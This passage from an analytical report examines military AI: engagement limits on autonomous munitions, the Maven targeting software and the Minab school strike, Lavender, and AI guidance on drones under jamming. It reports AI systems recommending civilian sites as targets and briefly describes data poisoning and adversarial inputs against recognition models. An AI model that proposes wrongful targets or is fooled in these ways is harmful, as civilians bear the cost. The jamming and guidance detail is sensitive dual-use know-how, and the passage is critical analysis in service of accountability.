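The assumption that errors are independent affects only the last column, since the expected numbers are the same without it. In practice, errors probably cluster, because if one farm truck resembles a rocket launcher, so will every other truck of that model. Clustering raises both the chance that the weapon makes no mistakes and the chance that it makes several together.

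An ammunition limit reduces the damage a weapon can do, but it doesn't make any single attack more likely to be right. With a maximum of four attacks, and vehicles that turn up in random order, the weapon would make roughly 0.4 wrong attacks on the quiet road and 1.4 on the busy one. The share of attacks that are wrong would hardly change from what it was without the limit.

A commander can't use a recogniser's test results alone to predict how many attacks will be wrong. The commander also needs an estimate of how many civilian vehicles the weapon will encounter, which is hard to make. On a public road, passing cars may be most of what the weapon's sensors detect, and the American civilian-harm estimate leaves them out.

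### How limits expire

Engagement limits reflect how people understood the scene when they set them. If the 6 military vehicles leave before the munition arrives, the last row of the table applies. Every attack the weapon makes will then be wrong, even though it is still within its box, hours and target type and the recogniser works exactly as it did in testing.

A long time window has a similar effect even if the military vehicles stay. Suppose they remain parked in the box while 30 civilian vehicles drive through every hour. A one-hour search then matches the first row of the table, and a five-hour search matches the second. A commander who extends the window from one hour to five has let the weapon classify another 120 civilian vehicles that nobody has seen yet. In this sense, the commander delegates more by extending the window, even if every other limit stays the same.

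When the target can move, the search area may have to grow with the time since launch. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s flew towards the estimated position of an enemy ship. If it found nothing there, it searched all the water that the ship could have reached since launch. A ship sailing at 30 knots could be anywhere within 5 nautical miles of its starting point after 10 minutes, and within 10 after 20 minutes. Doubling the time quadruples the area and, if shipping is evenly spread, the number of other vessels that the missile might find.

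The same concern ended the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, an American munition that could search 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers. It passed its tests, but according to CNAS, the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially with a larger search area or a longer mission. A data link would have let the weapon check with an operator, but it would have raised the cost and created a weakness the enemy could exploit.

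An approval can also stop being legally sufficient before an attack begins. Commanders must do everything feasible to verify that what they attack is a military objective, and Sari argues that this duty applies to the particular object and lasts until the attack begins. Establishing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher rather than a lorry. The British military manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a lawful target once the formation using it has moved elsewhere. Denmark and Norway say explicitly that a target's inclusion on an approved list is not enough without current intelligence.

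If Sari is right, a commander who approves a set of limits completes only part of the verification, and the weapon does the rest when it matches a particular object. The ICRC, which Sari quotes, also holds that advance instructions alone are insufficient precautions, but insists that people must make the legal judgement. On either view, a short window helps because the facts behind the approval have less time to change.

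### Two proposals for what commanders should do

If limits are to determine this much of the decision, commanders need to set them carefully. In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders write "advance control directives" for autonomous systems that will act too fast, too slowly or too far away for anyone to supervise. The idea is borrowed from medicine, where patients have been able to write advance care directives since the 1970s, stating what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves.

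Most of the work happens before the document is written. The commander meets with legal advisers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced operators, and they rehearse the mission in simulation at a speed people can follow. In the simulation, they slow down a cyber-defence system that acts in milliseconds and speed up an underwater vehicle that may do nothing of interest for weeks. They use the results to decide what the system may do in which circumstances, and what it should do about things outside its task. For example, they decide whether an autonomous vessel that comes across a stranded boat should help and give away its position.

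The directive would cover nine subjects. It would describe the system's capabilities and weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can cope with, the missions it may carry out, and the legal rules that apply. It would record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and state who is responsible for which functions, from the manufacturer to troops working alongside the machine. It would also set out safety procedures, plans for recovering damaged equipment, and the records the system must keep for later review. The commander who signs the directive must know the system in detail. More senior commanders need only a summary of the system's main decision points, but they accept ultimate responsibility for using the system.

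Devitt acknowledges a weakness in the analogy with advance care directives. Much evidence shows that these directives often fail to produce the outcomes that matter to patients, because illnesses take unexpected turns and few conversations are deep enough to cover them. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions they have planned for, and that the machine will not later depart from the agreement.

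That reply deals with disobedience, but the main problem is that circumstances can change after the order is given. A patient's directive usually reaches a doctor or relative who can see that circumstances have changed and ask what the patient would have wanted. When a munition is out of contact, no one can reinterpret its orders in this way. Its inability to depart from the plan, reassuring while the plan fits the situation, then becomes dangerous.

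Deveraux proposes something closer to ordinary military planning. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times, Deveraux complains, without telling commanders what they must do before they use one. The monograph's answer has four parts:

- **Certification:** the people who plan and launch these weapons hold a specific qualification, which they earn through coursework and simulated missions.
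- **Authority:** written policy states which commanders may release which weapons. A joint task force or division might control those that hunt deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion could release less controversial ones.
- **Restrictions:** policy forbids certain uses outright, and staff work through a checklist for everything else.
- **Accountability:** units report and investigate attacks that go wrong, and a shared database, like the one for aviation accidents, spreads the lessons.

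The checklist covers flight paths, engagement areas and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. It also calls for commanders to narrow the permitted targets for each phase of the operation and to state in their orders what justifies using the weapon, such as jammed communications or a lack of air support. Deveraux prefers listing a few forbidden uses to listing a few permitted ones, because this leaves commanders room to judge the situation.

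The proposals differ most in what counts as enough human judgement. Deveraux considers it enough for a trained and certified staff to have completed the planning process for a lawful attack. This view builds on Work's principle that a person exercises appropriate judgement if the weapon's actions follow directly from a deliberate human decision to attack. Devitt asks more of the individual commander, who must have worked through what the system might do in enough detail to foresee the consequences. In Devitt's view, the commander cannot be fully responsible if others withheld relevant facts.

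Deveraux's version would suit a brigade that has hours to prepare. Devitt's better suits systems whose missions people can rehearse long beforehand, such as a ship's defences or an underwater patrol. It would be difficult to complete for a supply route that the enemy started using last night. The two could work together. A directive would set the outer limits for a type of weapon, and a checklist would narrow them for each mission.

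Neither Devitt's nine items nor Deveraux's checklist includes an estimate of how many attacks will be wrong. A commander could complete either one without knowing whether to expect one mistake in ten attacks or one in three. Staff could make a rough estimate from just the recogniser's tested error rates and a recent count of the traffic in the box, and revise it whenever the count changes.

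## Software that proposes and assigns targets for a whole force

Limits on a munition apply to a single mission in one area, but an operational headquarters has to choose among thousands of possible targets and divide them among aircraft, ships and ground units. Headquarters increasingly do this with orchestration software, which combines sensor data and assigns targets and tasks to many weapons. A person usually still approves each attack, but the software affects which targets that person sees and in what order.

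The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, the image-recognition effort the Pentagon began in 2017. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", with its own line in the defence budget. The change was due to take full effect by the end of September, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026).

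### From sensor feeds to a strike

Maven starts with sensor feeds, such as drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. At Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Analysts used to collect this material from separate systems, sometimes as printouts from different rooms. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, says they spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

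The next step is fusion, which puts data from different sources on one map. If a radar signal comes from the same spot as a vehicle in a satellite photo, the user sees them together and may reasonably conclude that the vehicle carries the radar. If that conclusion is wrong, every later step relies on the mistake.

Maven gets candidate targets from two sources. Image-recognition models label objects in the video and draw a yellow box around each, and analysts are supposed to confirm the labels. Maven also searches military databases of known sites, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). A building wrongly listed as part of a base remains a candidate until somebody corrects the entry, so this default can determine the outcome.

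Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that commanders can have the system list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Suppose it lists 600 candidates overnight, staff have time to examine the top 60 before the commander's morning meeting, and the commander approves 50. A person has approved every attack, but the commander rejected only 10 candidates, while the ranking excluded 540 that nobody examined. If someone changes the ranking to give missile launchers more weight than radar stations, a different 60 will reach the meeting, and radar stations can drop out without anyone deciding to spare them.

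When the software ranks a good target too low, the attacker mostly loses an opportunity. The danger to civilians comes from wrong entries that rank high, because they reach the commander already marked as important.

The software then matches weapons to targets. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user picks a target, gets a list of aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, and can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The Decoder, citing the Guardian, reports that the software also considers stockpiles and how weapons performed against similar targets, and evaluates the legal grounds for a strike. The option at the top of the list is another default. If the list puts the fastest option first, a nearby jet with a large bomb will appear above a drone 20 minutes away with a small missile, even if the drone would endanger fewer people. Staff must still estimate the civilian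 harm, but they will probably begin with the jet.

Users approve targets on the same screen where the software proposes them. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that people previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Those transfers were slow, but each one could bring a doubtful target to another person's attention.

After the attack, the software helps staff assess the damage and can produce a new target list within minutes. Errors in the assessment can also carry over into that list. If a destroyed launcher is wrongly recorded as intact, the software may assign another crew to bomb the wreckage, and the strike could hit anyone who has come to look at it.

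The gain in speed seems to be large. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. There is less evidence that the targets are better chosen. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Civilian harm increased when the United States introduced Maven there, though this does not by itself show that Maven was the cause.

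### Delta, Svod and Glaz/Groza

Maven is mainly a tool for finding and choosing targets, while Ukraine's Delta does more to coordinate the force. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande trace Delta to 2016, when volunteers drew up a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas. Developers later added tools to keep drones out of each other's way, tell friend from foe, send messages, and stream live video with AI analysis. Delta also takes in satellite images, data from acoustic sensors, and reports that civilians send through a chatbot. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of around 400 types, and its units would struggle to keep track of them without a shared network.

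With Delta, a person still decides whether to attack. A typical mission with one small drone needs three to six people, including a commander who makes that decision. Delta largely determines what the commander knows and which drones are available. If one unit marks a farmhouse as an enemy position on a shared map, other units see the same mark. This saves them work, but it also spreads the mistake if the first unit was wrong.

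Russian military writers have repeatedly named Delta as a Ukrainian advantage, and Russia is building an equivalent called Svod. Russian drone units already use Glaz/Groza, a set of programs that civilians developed to meet demand from the front. Russia has effectively shelved a more ambitious, 20-year-old plan to network all its forces. Bondar and Mande do not report that either Svod or Glaz/Groza chooses targets without a person, and much less is public about them than about Maven.

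### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's best-known systems produce lists of targets. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures. Lavender reportedly marked individuals in Gaza as suspected militants.

The main claims about Lavender come from 972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet that interviewed Israeli intelligence officers. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* relates the claims that officers approved targets after only a few seconds of review and could kill up to 20 civilians for each junior Hamas operative the system flagged. It also reports that Israeli forces largely ignored the system's 10% false-positive rate.

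The Israeli military denied the central claims when the magazine published them in April 2024. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces may attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently.

The two sides agree that a person was involved between the software's output and the strike, but disagree about what that person did. If one in ten of the people flagged was not a militant, a list of 1,000 names would include about 100 non-militants. Independent examination could remove many of them, but a review lasting a few seconds would catch only the most obvious mistakes.

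The alleged allowance of 20 civilians for each junior operative targeted would also be a default, settling much of the commander's judgement about excessive harm before anyone had considered the particular attack. It would also make each misidentification worse, because a civilian wrongly flagged as a militant would not count towards the 20. An attack could therefore kill 21 civilians and still appear to be within the allowance.

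### The thousand targets in Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. By the next day, Central Command had announced that the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. NTD's *US Strikes More Than 1,000 Targets in Iran on First Day* (2026) attributed the total to American and Israeli forces together. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeated the figure at a Pentagon briefing on 2 March. The figure seems to cover only American strikes, because Caine describes Israel's separately in the official transcript, the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*.

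Responsible Statecraft reports that Central Command credited AI for this pace, but neither Caine nor Hegseth mentioned AI at the briefing. Caine credited months, and in some cases years, of planning against these targets. The official praise for AI came on 11 March, when Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in a video that AI tools could turn work that took hours or days "into seconds". Cooper did not name a system and said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*.

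The official totals also suggest that many of the first day's targets came from lists prepared in advance. These totals come from Caine, a Central Command fact sheet in WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, Cooper's video, and a White House count that Klare reports.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First 48 hours | More than 1,250 | 625 |
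| First 12 days | More than 5,500 | About 460 |
| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | About 340 |

If the first two counts are comparable, American forces hit only about 250 new targets on the second day. One would expect this of a force that starts with prepared targets and then has to find more. The thousand targets therefore don't measure how many Maven can find in a day. The counts also don't show how much AI contributed, because they are rounded and the supply of aircraft and munitions affects the pace too.

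Press reports say more about AI's role than the official statements do. According to a Washington Post report quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, Maven, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Defense One likewise describes Claude as an add-on that helps users work with Maven's other parts, many of which are older than any large language model. The reports therefore disagree mostly about Claude's role, and the claim that Maven as a whole proposed targets is fairly well supported.

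Responsible Statecraft argues that people cannot verify a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds. However, staff can work in parallel and well ahead of time. Fifty analysts could spend two hours on each of 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week. Those hours are useful only if the analysts have current information, which they lacked for at least one target.

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The building had once belonged to the military base next door but was fenced off from it some time between 2013 and 2016. An intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 and wrote a note, but the people choosing targets never saw it because the computer systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick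 thousands of targets*. Sources also told CNN that officials ignored the Pentagon target-development platform's alerts about out-of-date intelligence for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

AI's part in the strike remains in dispute. In March, sources told reporters that people were to blame (e.g., Semafor, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). By September, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review were listing overreliance on AI among the failures, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site (cited in EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab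 Strike*, 2026).

These accounts are compatible. People failed to correct a database, the software turned the old entry into a proposed target, and other people accepted the proposal. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion, may be part of why they accepted it. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. These changes may help, but an AI check can repeat the error it is meant to catch. In November 2026 the testing company Vals reported that a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, marked the same school as a military target in 69 to 72% of simulated trials (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026)).

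### Is command software a weapon?

In July 2026 Bondar and Mande argued that software that proposes and assigns targets for a whole force should count as an autonomous weapon. They start from the Pentagon's definition, which depends on what a system can do and does not require it to fly or explode. But officials tend to apply the definition to drones and munitions, while software at a headquarters combines the sensor data, assigns the targets and directs the force. Bondar and Mande expect such software to do all this without an operator soon. They want the definition to cover it before then, through the revision of the directive that the White House ordered in June.

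Suppose an army launches 50 cheap drones that have cameras but no recognition software. A distant server examines their video, picks out vehicles and sends each drone to a set of coordinates, and nobody approves the choices. The drones only fly where the server directs them, so a review of the drones alone would miss the part of the system that chooses whom to kill. Bondar and Mande are surely right on this point, since software still chooses the targets when it runs on a server instead of in the munition.

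Their proposal is harder to assess because they describe its scope in two ways. The formal definition covers any software or munition that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. But they also say the directive would then cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is a much broader category.

| Software | Who starts the attack | Formal definition | Wider wording |
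|---|---|---|---|
| Ammunition resupply planner | A commander, separately | No | Arguably |
| Planner for daily air missions | The commander who approves the missions | No | Yes |
| Maven, as officials describe its use | The user who orders the strike | No | Yes |
| Server that directs drones without approval | The server | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows are realistic. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has studied how AI tools could speed up ammunition supply for artillery units and the 72-hour cycle for planning air missions. Both kinds of work help to kill people, as does much of a headquarters' other work. Georgia Tech (2026) points out that Cold War command systems anticipated today's decision-support software, so a wide definition could also cover tools that armies have used for decades. If reviewers had to treat all these tools as autonomous weapons, they would have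 less time for the few that might start an attack without a person.

Noah Tan, writing for Just Security, thinks the directive should be updated but not overhauled. Tan would keep the existing categories and have the Pentagon explain how they apply to difficult cases, such as what Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out actions in several steps. Tan says it is unclear where this fits in the directive. Tan also concedes that autonomy may come to reside mainly in a network of connected platforms rather than in any single weapon, which could make rules written for weapon systems harder to apply.

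That concession brings Tan fairly close to Bondar and Mande's formal definition. The Pentagon could address the case of the 50 drones by stating that a server and the drones it directs are a single weapon system, and that the usual test applies to the whole system. This would cover the dangerous case without classifying an ammunition planner as a weapon, so Tan's approach seems better, provided the update includes such a statement. If it only adds examples of drones and munitions, the gap will remain.

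Maven's status could also change. Bondar and Mande describe it as built for intelligence and targeting, not for directing thousands of drones in real time. It now proposes targets for people to review, but a former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that, as a program of record, it could in theory become a command platform that does the targeting itself. If it began assigning and launching attacks without approval, it would move to the last row of the table, even if most of its code stayed the same.

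If people made the final decisions in the Minab strike, as officials say, Maven was not an autonomous weapon there under either definition. Evaluators could still test for the kinds of errors that occurred. They could measure how often highly ranked targets turn out to be wrong, how old the intelligence behind them is, and how often staff reject a proposal. Bondar and Mande ask for similar evaluation, with analysis after each mission and an assessment of where the software fails. The Pentagon could require such evaluation for any software that ranks targets, whether or not it calls the software a weapon.

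## Onboard AI when communications are jammed

Most attack drones in Ukraine depend on a radio link to a pilot. The most common type, the first-person-view (FPV) drone, carries a camera and an explosive charge, and its pilot steers it through video goggles. If the link fails before impact, the pilot can no longer aim. Bondar and Mande, at CSIS, call this link a "tether" and consider it the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. Developers have responded with edge AI, which runs on the drone's own computer and takes over part of the pilot's work. Depending on the software, it may do anything from steering for the last few seconds to choosing the target.

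### Why links fail

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a drone's link uses, so the drone's receiver can't pick out the pilot's commands. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS study based on dozens of interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers, describes two kinds of Russian jammer. Powerful stations disrupt large areas, while portable jammers protect a valuable object within about 200 to 300 metres. Unmanned Airspace's *NATO should prioritise rapid expansion of C-UAS capabilities* quotes the British research institute RUSI as calling short-range jammers "now ubiquitous" on Russian vehicles and fighting positions. Ukrainian jammers frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones too.

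Links also fail without enemy action. Hills, buildings and large trees can block the signal, especially as a drone descends towards its target. Over longer distances, the Earth's curvature also blocks it. On flat ground, the radio horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the two antennas' heights in metres. With a 4-metre mast, a pilot can reach a drone flying at 100 metres from about 49 km away, but only from about 21 km if it drops to 10 metres. The strike drones that Ukraine sends against Russian supply lines have ranges of 30 to 200 km, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, so a direct link cannot cover much of that range.

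Delay is a problem even when the link works. CSIS reports lags of two to three seconds, in which a truck doing 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres. Transmitting also endangers the crew, because the enemy can trace the control signal back to them and shell their position. A crew may therefore prefer radio silence even when nobody is jamming.

### The radio arithmetic

In open space, a signal's power spreads out as it travels, so the power that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot's transmitter and the jammer are equally powerful, the strength of the jamming relative to the control signal at the drone is:

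(distance to the pilot ÷ distance to the jammer)²

For a drone 8 km from its pilot and 0.5 km from a jammer, that is (8 ÷ 0.5)² = 16² = 256. This is about 24 decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten.

Now put the jammer on the target and have the drone fly straight towards it from 8.5 km away:

| Distance to target | Distance to pilot | Jamming relative to control signal | In decibels |
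|---|---|---|---|
| 4.25 km | 4.25 km | 1 | 0 |
| 2 km | 6.5 km | 11 | 10 |
| 1 km | 7.5 km | 56 | 18 |
| 0.5 km | 8 km | 256 | 24 |
| 0.2 km | 8.3 km | 1,700 | 32 |

The link therefore tends to fail near the target, where the pilot first sees it clearly and has the last chance to turn away. Turning up the power is not much of a remedy, because the pilot would need 256 times the jammer's power to match it at 0.5 km and would be far easier to find. Even a jammer with a tenth of the pilot's power would have a signal about 26 times stronger at that point.

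Real links also depend on terrain, antennas and how much noise the radio tolerates. The calculation covers only the commands sent to the drone. The drone sends video back to a receiver near the pilot, where a jammer 8.5 km away has no distance advantage. The pilot may therefore be able to see a target but not steer the drone.

### From camera image to steering

Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French institute Ifri, describe the usual equipment as a camera and a small computer fitted alongside the drone's normal flight electronics. A module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs about $50 to $100, according to CSIS. In general terms, the software works through a chain of steps, many times a second:

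- **Image:** the camera delivers a grid of pixels.
- **Detection:** the software marks parts of the image that may contain an object.
- **Classification:** it gives each object a label and a score, such as "truck, 0.8".
- **Tracking:** it matches an object from one image to the next and predicts where it will be.
- **Guidance:** it turns the object's position in the image into steering. If the truck drifts left of centre, the drone turns left.

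Some drones skip the middle of the chain by using basic trackers. Kostiuk and colleagues point out that these trackers follow a patch of contrast and need no training. This works for a dark truck on a pale road but may fail when the truck drives into the shade of trees. More advanced systems use trained models that can tell types of object apart, which helps them keep following the right one in a cluttered scene. For the final approach, though, the researchers find that fairly simple computer vision currently beats more complex AI because it is faster and cheaper.

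In a demonstration for CSIS, The Fourth Law showed terminal guidance, which steers a drone automatically over the last stretch of an attack. The pilot found a moving truck on the screen and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck and the software took over. One algorithm followed the truck, another flew the drone, and a neural network kept refining the truck's outline.

Jammers can also disrupt navigation by drowning out satellite positioning or feeding a drone false coordinates. Onboard software can navigate without satellite positioning, and this doesn't require it to choose anything to attack. It can compare the roads, rivers and contours below the drone with stored satellite images, a method that Ukraine's defence ministry describes in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). It can also estimate the drone's movement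 from the way the ground shifts between images. Small errors in these estimates add up (1% of a 50 km flight is 500 metres), so the two methods work well together. CSIS reports that Ukraine's long-range drones follow routes of more than 1,000 waypoints and have to cross a 60 km wide belt of jammers along the Russian border.

### Following a target and finding one

*Ukrainian Drones*, a report on the AI-guided Bumblebee quadcopter, describes a strike on a warehouse. The pilot chose the building and toggled a switch to hand control to the software. The drone lost its signal on the way down, adjusted its own speed and heading, and exploded against an outside wall. Software steered the drone, but a person had selected the target, so the drone was semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's terms. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, machine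 vision lets a drone store the image of a target and stay locked on to it as it moves.

Finding a target is a different task, because the software has to search a scene, compare the objects in it and choose one. ZIR, another Ukrainian company, sells a kit that detects targets automatically and locks on from 1 km away. If a pilot accepts or rejects what the kit proposes, the pilot still selects the target. But ZIR is also working towards missions in which a crew would upload instructions before launch and the drone would locate and attack targets inside a zone without any communication. The software would then select the target, quite possibly with the same camera and trained model.

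The distinction can break down when a tracker loses sight of its target. Suppose a pilot locks on to the leading truck in a column of three, and smoke hides all of them for two seconds. When the view clears, the software resumes tracking whichever truck best fits its prediction. If that is the second truck, the software has in effect selected a new target, though nobody intended it to. This hardly matters in a military convoy, but it matters a great deal on a public road, where the next vehicle might be a bus.

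Even when the software never switches targets, terminal guidance leaves a person less time to change their mind. CSIS reports that typical recognition ranges have grown from 300 metres to about 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in good conditions. At 90 km/h, a drone covers 300 metres in 12 seconds, 1 km in 40 seconds and 2 km in 80 seconds. Locking on from further away lets a pilot commit the drone before it enters the jammer's range, but the pilot must then decide earlier, with a poorer view, and may be unable to stop the drone for more than a minute.

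### What fits on a small computer

The camera limits how much detail the software has to work with. At 1 km, a camera with a 60-degree field of view and an image 640 pixels wide covers about 1,150 metres of ground from side to side, or 1.8 metres per pixel, so a 7-metre tank is only 4 pixels wide. The same tank is about 13 pixels wide at 300 metres and 39 at 100 metres. A zoom lens would help, but the drone would then see less of its surroundings.

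A sharper camera also needs more computing power. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of pixels and, for a typical image-recognition network, roughly quadruples the computation. A processor that handled 20 images a second would then manage 5, and a drone flying at 90 km/h would travel 5 metres between images instead of 1.25. A faster processor uses more of the battery and adds weight and expense to a drone meant to be used only once.

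Ukrainian developers therefore train small models on small datasets. These models run on cheap chips and are quick to retrain, but they generally handle fewer types of objects and scenes. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, crews also have to choose day or night sensors before the mission, and can't swap a guidance system between types of drone in the field.

Setting the required recognition confidence involves a compromise too. The scores below are invented, but the pattern is typical:

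| Object | Score for "tank" | Accepted at 0.5? | Accepted at 0.7? | Accepted at 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank in the open | 0.94 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inflatable tank | 0.91 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Burnt-out tank | 0.82 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tractor | 0.61 | Yes | No | No |
| Tank under a net | 0.56 | Yes | No | No |

A threshold of 0.5 accepts both working tanks, along with three objects that the drone shouldn't attack. Raising it to 0.7 rejects the tractor but also the tank under the net. No threshold can accept that tank and reject the tractor, because the tractor scores higher. The inflatable tank passes at every threshold shown because it looks like a tank. The number of mistakes in practice also depends on how many tractors are in the search area.

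### What the hit rates show

The best-known figures come from the 2025 CSIS study, which reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%, and that a crew may need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The two claims are roughly consistent, because a 15% success rate means about seven drones per hit and a 75% rate means about 1.3. However, the study relies on interviews, some with companies that sell guidance modules, rather than on a trial in which the same crews attacked similar targets with and without the software.

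The size of the improvement depends on the pilot's skill. Frontline operators told CSIS that most small FPV missions succeed 10 to 15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50%. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* reports that a Ukrainian official gave the same 30 to 50% for manually flown drones in 2024. Small Wars Journal (2026) puts FPV drones at 20 to 50% but warns that the data are fragmentary. Software with a 75% hit rate succeeds almost twice as often as a pilot who hits 40% of the time and five times as often as one who hits 15%, so novices probably gain most. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

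*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes the six months that Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer with no commercial interest in drones, served on an FPV team. Jalopnik's *Why Cheap FPV Drones Aren't The Future Of Airpower* puts the success rate from his account at around 20 to 30%. Jamming was one problem, but parts also failed often, and rain or nightfall could ground the drones. If such faults stop 30 drones out of 100 before they get near a target, even perfect terminal guidance can't bring the overall rate above 70%. The 70–80% figure therefore probably either leaves out many drones that never got close enough to lock on or reflects good equipment and good weather.

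AI guidance was still rare when CSIS published its figures. Of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine contracted for in 2024, only 10,000, or about 0.5%, definitely used it (Breaking Defense, 2025). *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that it then spread to large numbers of FPV drones in 2025 and to longer-range strike drones in 2026. RSIS cites 130 analyst-assessed strikes on Russian logistics vehicles by intermediate-range drones in May 2026 alone. This is good evidence that the drones work when used in large numbers, but without the number of launches it does not give a hit rate.

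Some of the highest reported success rates are for an easier task, attacking other aircraft. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the Ukrainian state-linked outlet UNITED24 Media, credits AI-assisted interceptor drones with success rates "as high as 95%". Aircraft usually stand out against the sky and rarely have civilian traffic around them, so this figure is weak evidence of how well AI-assisted drones perform in attacks on a road.

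Hit rates also don't measure whether the target was the right one. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot recalled a 20 km strike, impossible without AI guidance, on what "appeared to be" a Russian tank. If the tank had been an inflatable decoy, the strike would still have counted as a hit for the guidance system. Software that follows objects almost perfectly may be poor at choosing them, so even if the 80% figure for terminal guidance is accurate, it would not support letting a drone find its own targets.

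### Smoke, darkness and deception

Fog, rain, snow and darkness all degrade ordinary camera images, and according to CSIS, so do dense urban areas. Smoke can hide a target completely. A thermal camera works at night and can see through some smoke, but its images look different from ordinary ones, so the model needs training on thermal images as well. A running engine appears bright, while a vehicle that has stood in the cold for hours may barely show. Trench Art's *Fog Can Blind FPV Drones & Jamming Can Ground Them* (2025) claims that AI drones can fly through both fog and jamming. It is plausible that a drone could cross a bank of fog, since an autopilot can hold a course without camera images. Recognising a truck inside the fog is much harder, because software can't restore detail the camera never captured.

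Armies also deceive recognition software. Both sides in Ukraine put out inflatable tanks and fake artillery. CSIS reports that these decoys confuse recognition software, but also that AI can spot decoys that fool the human eye. Both can be true because a model trained on last month's decoys may detect them but still mistake a new design for a real weapon. Camouflage instead pushes a real target's score below the threshold.

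Subtler tricks exploit how models learn. ARI, an American policy group, warned in April 2026 of adversarial inputs, which are patterns that make a model mislabel an object but would not fool a person. It also warned of data poisoning, in which an enemy plants misleading examples in the training data. Some Ukrainian developers train their models partly on open-source data, including images from social media, where an enemy can also post images.

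Even without enemy interference, a model can make mistakes when a scene is unfamiliar. For example, ARI says a model trained on overhead images of Houston would not perform well on images of Russia or Germany. The model may still give its wrong answers high confidence scores. That undermines the confidence threshold as a safeguard, because raising it removes mistakes only if they tend to score low.

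Deception can also shift the danger on to civilians. An attacker that strikes an inflatable tank wastes a drone. But if an army moves ammunition in delivery vans, the attacker has a reason to add vans to the list of targets, which puts every real delivery driver in the area at risk. ZIR's model already recognises civilian cars and minivans, as well as tanks and artillery, but it does not identify what they are being used for.

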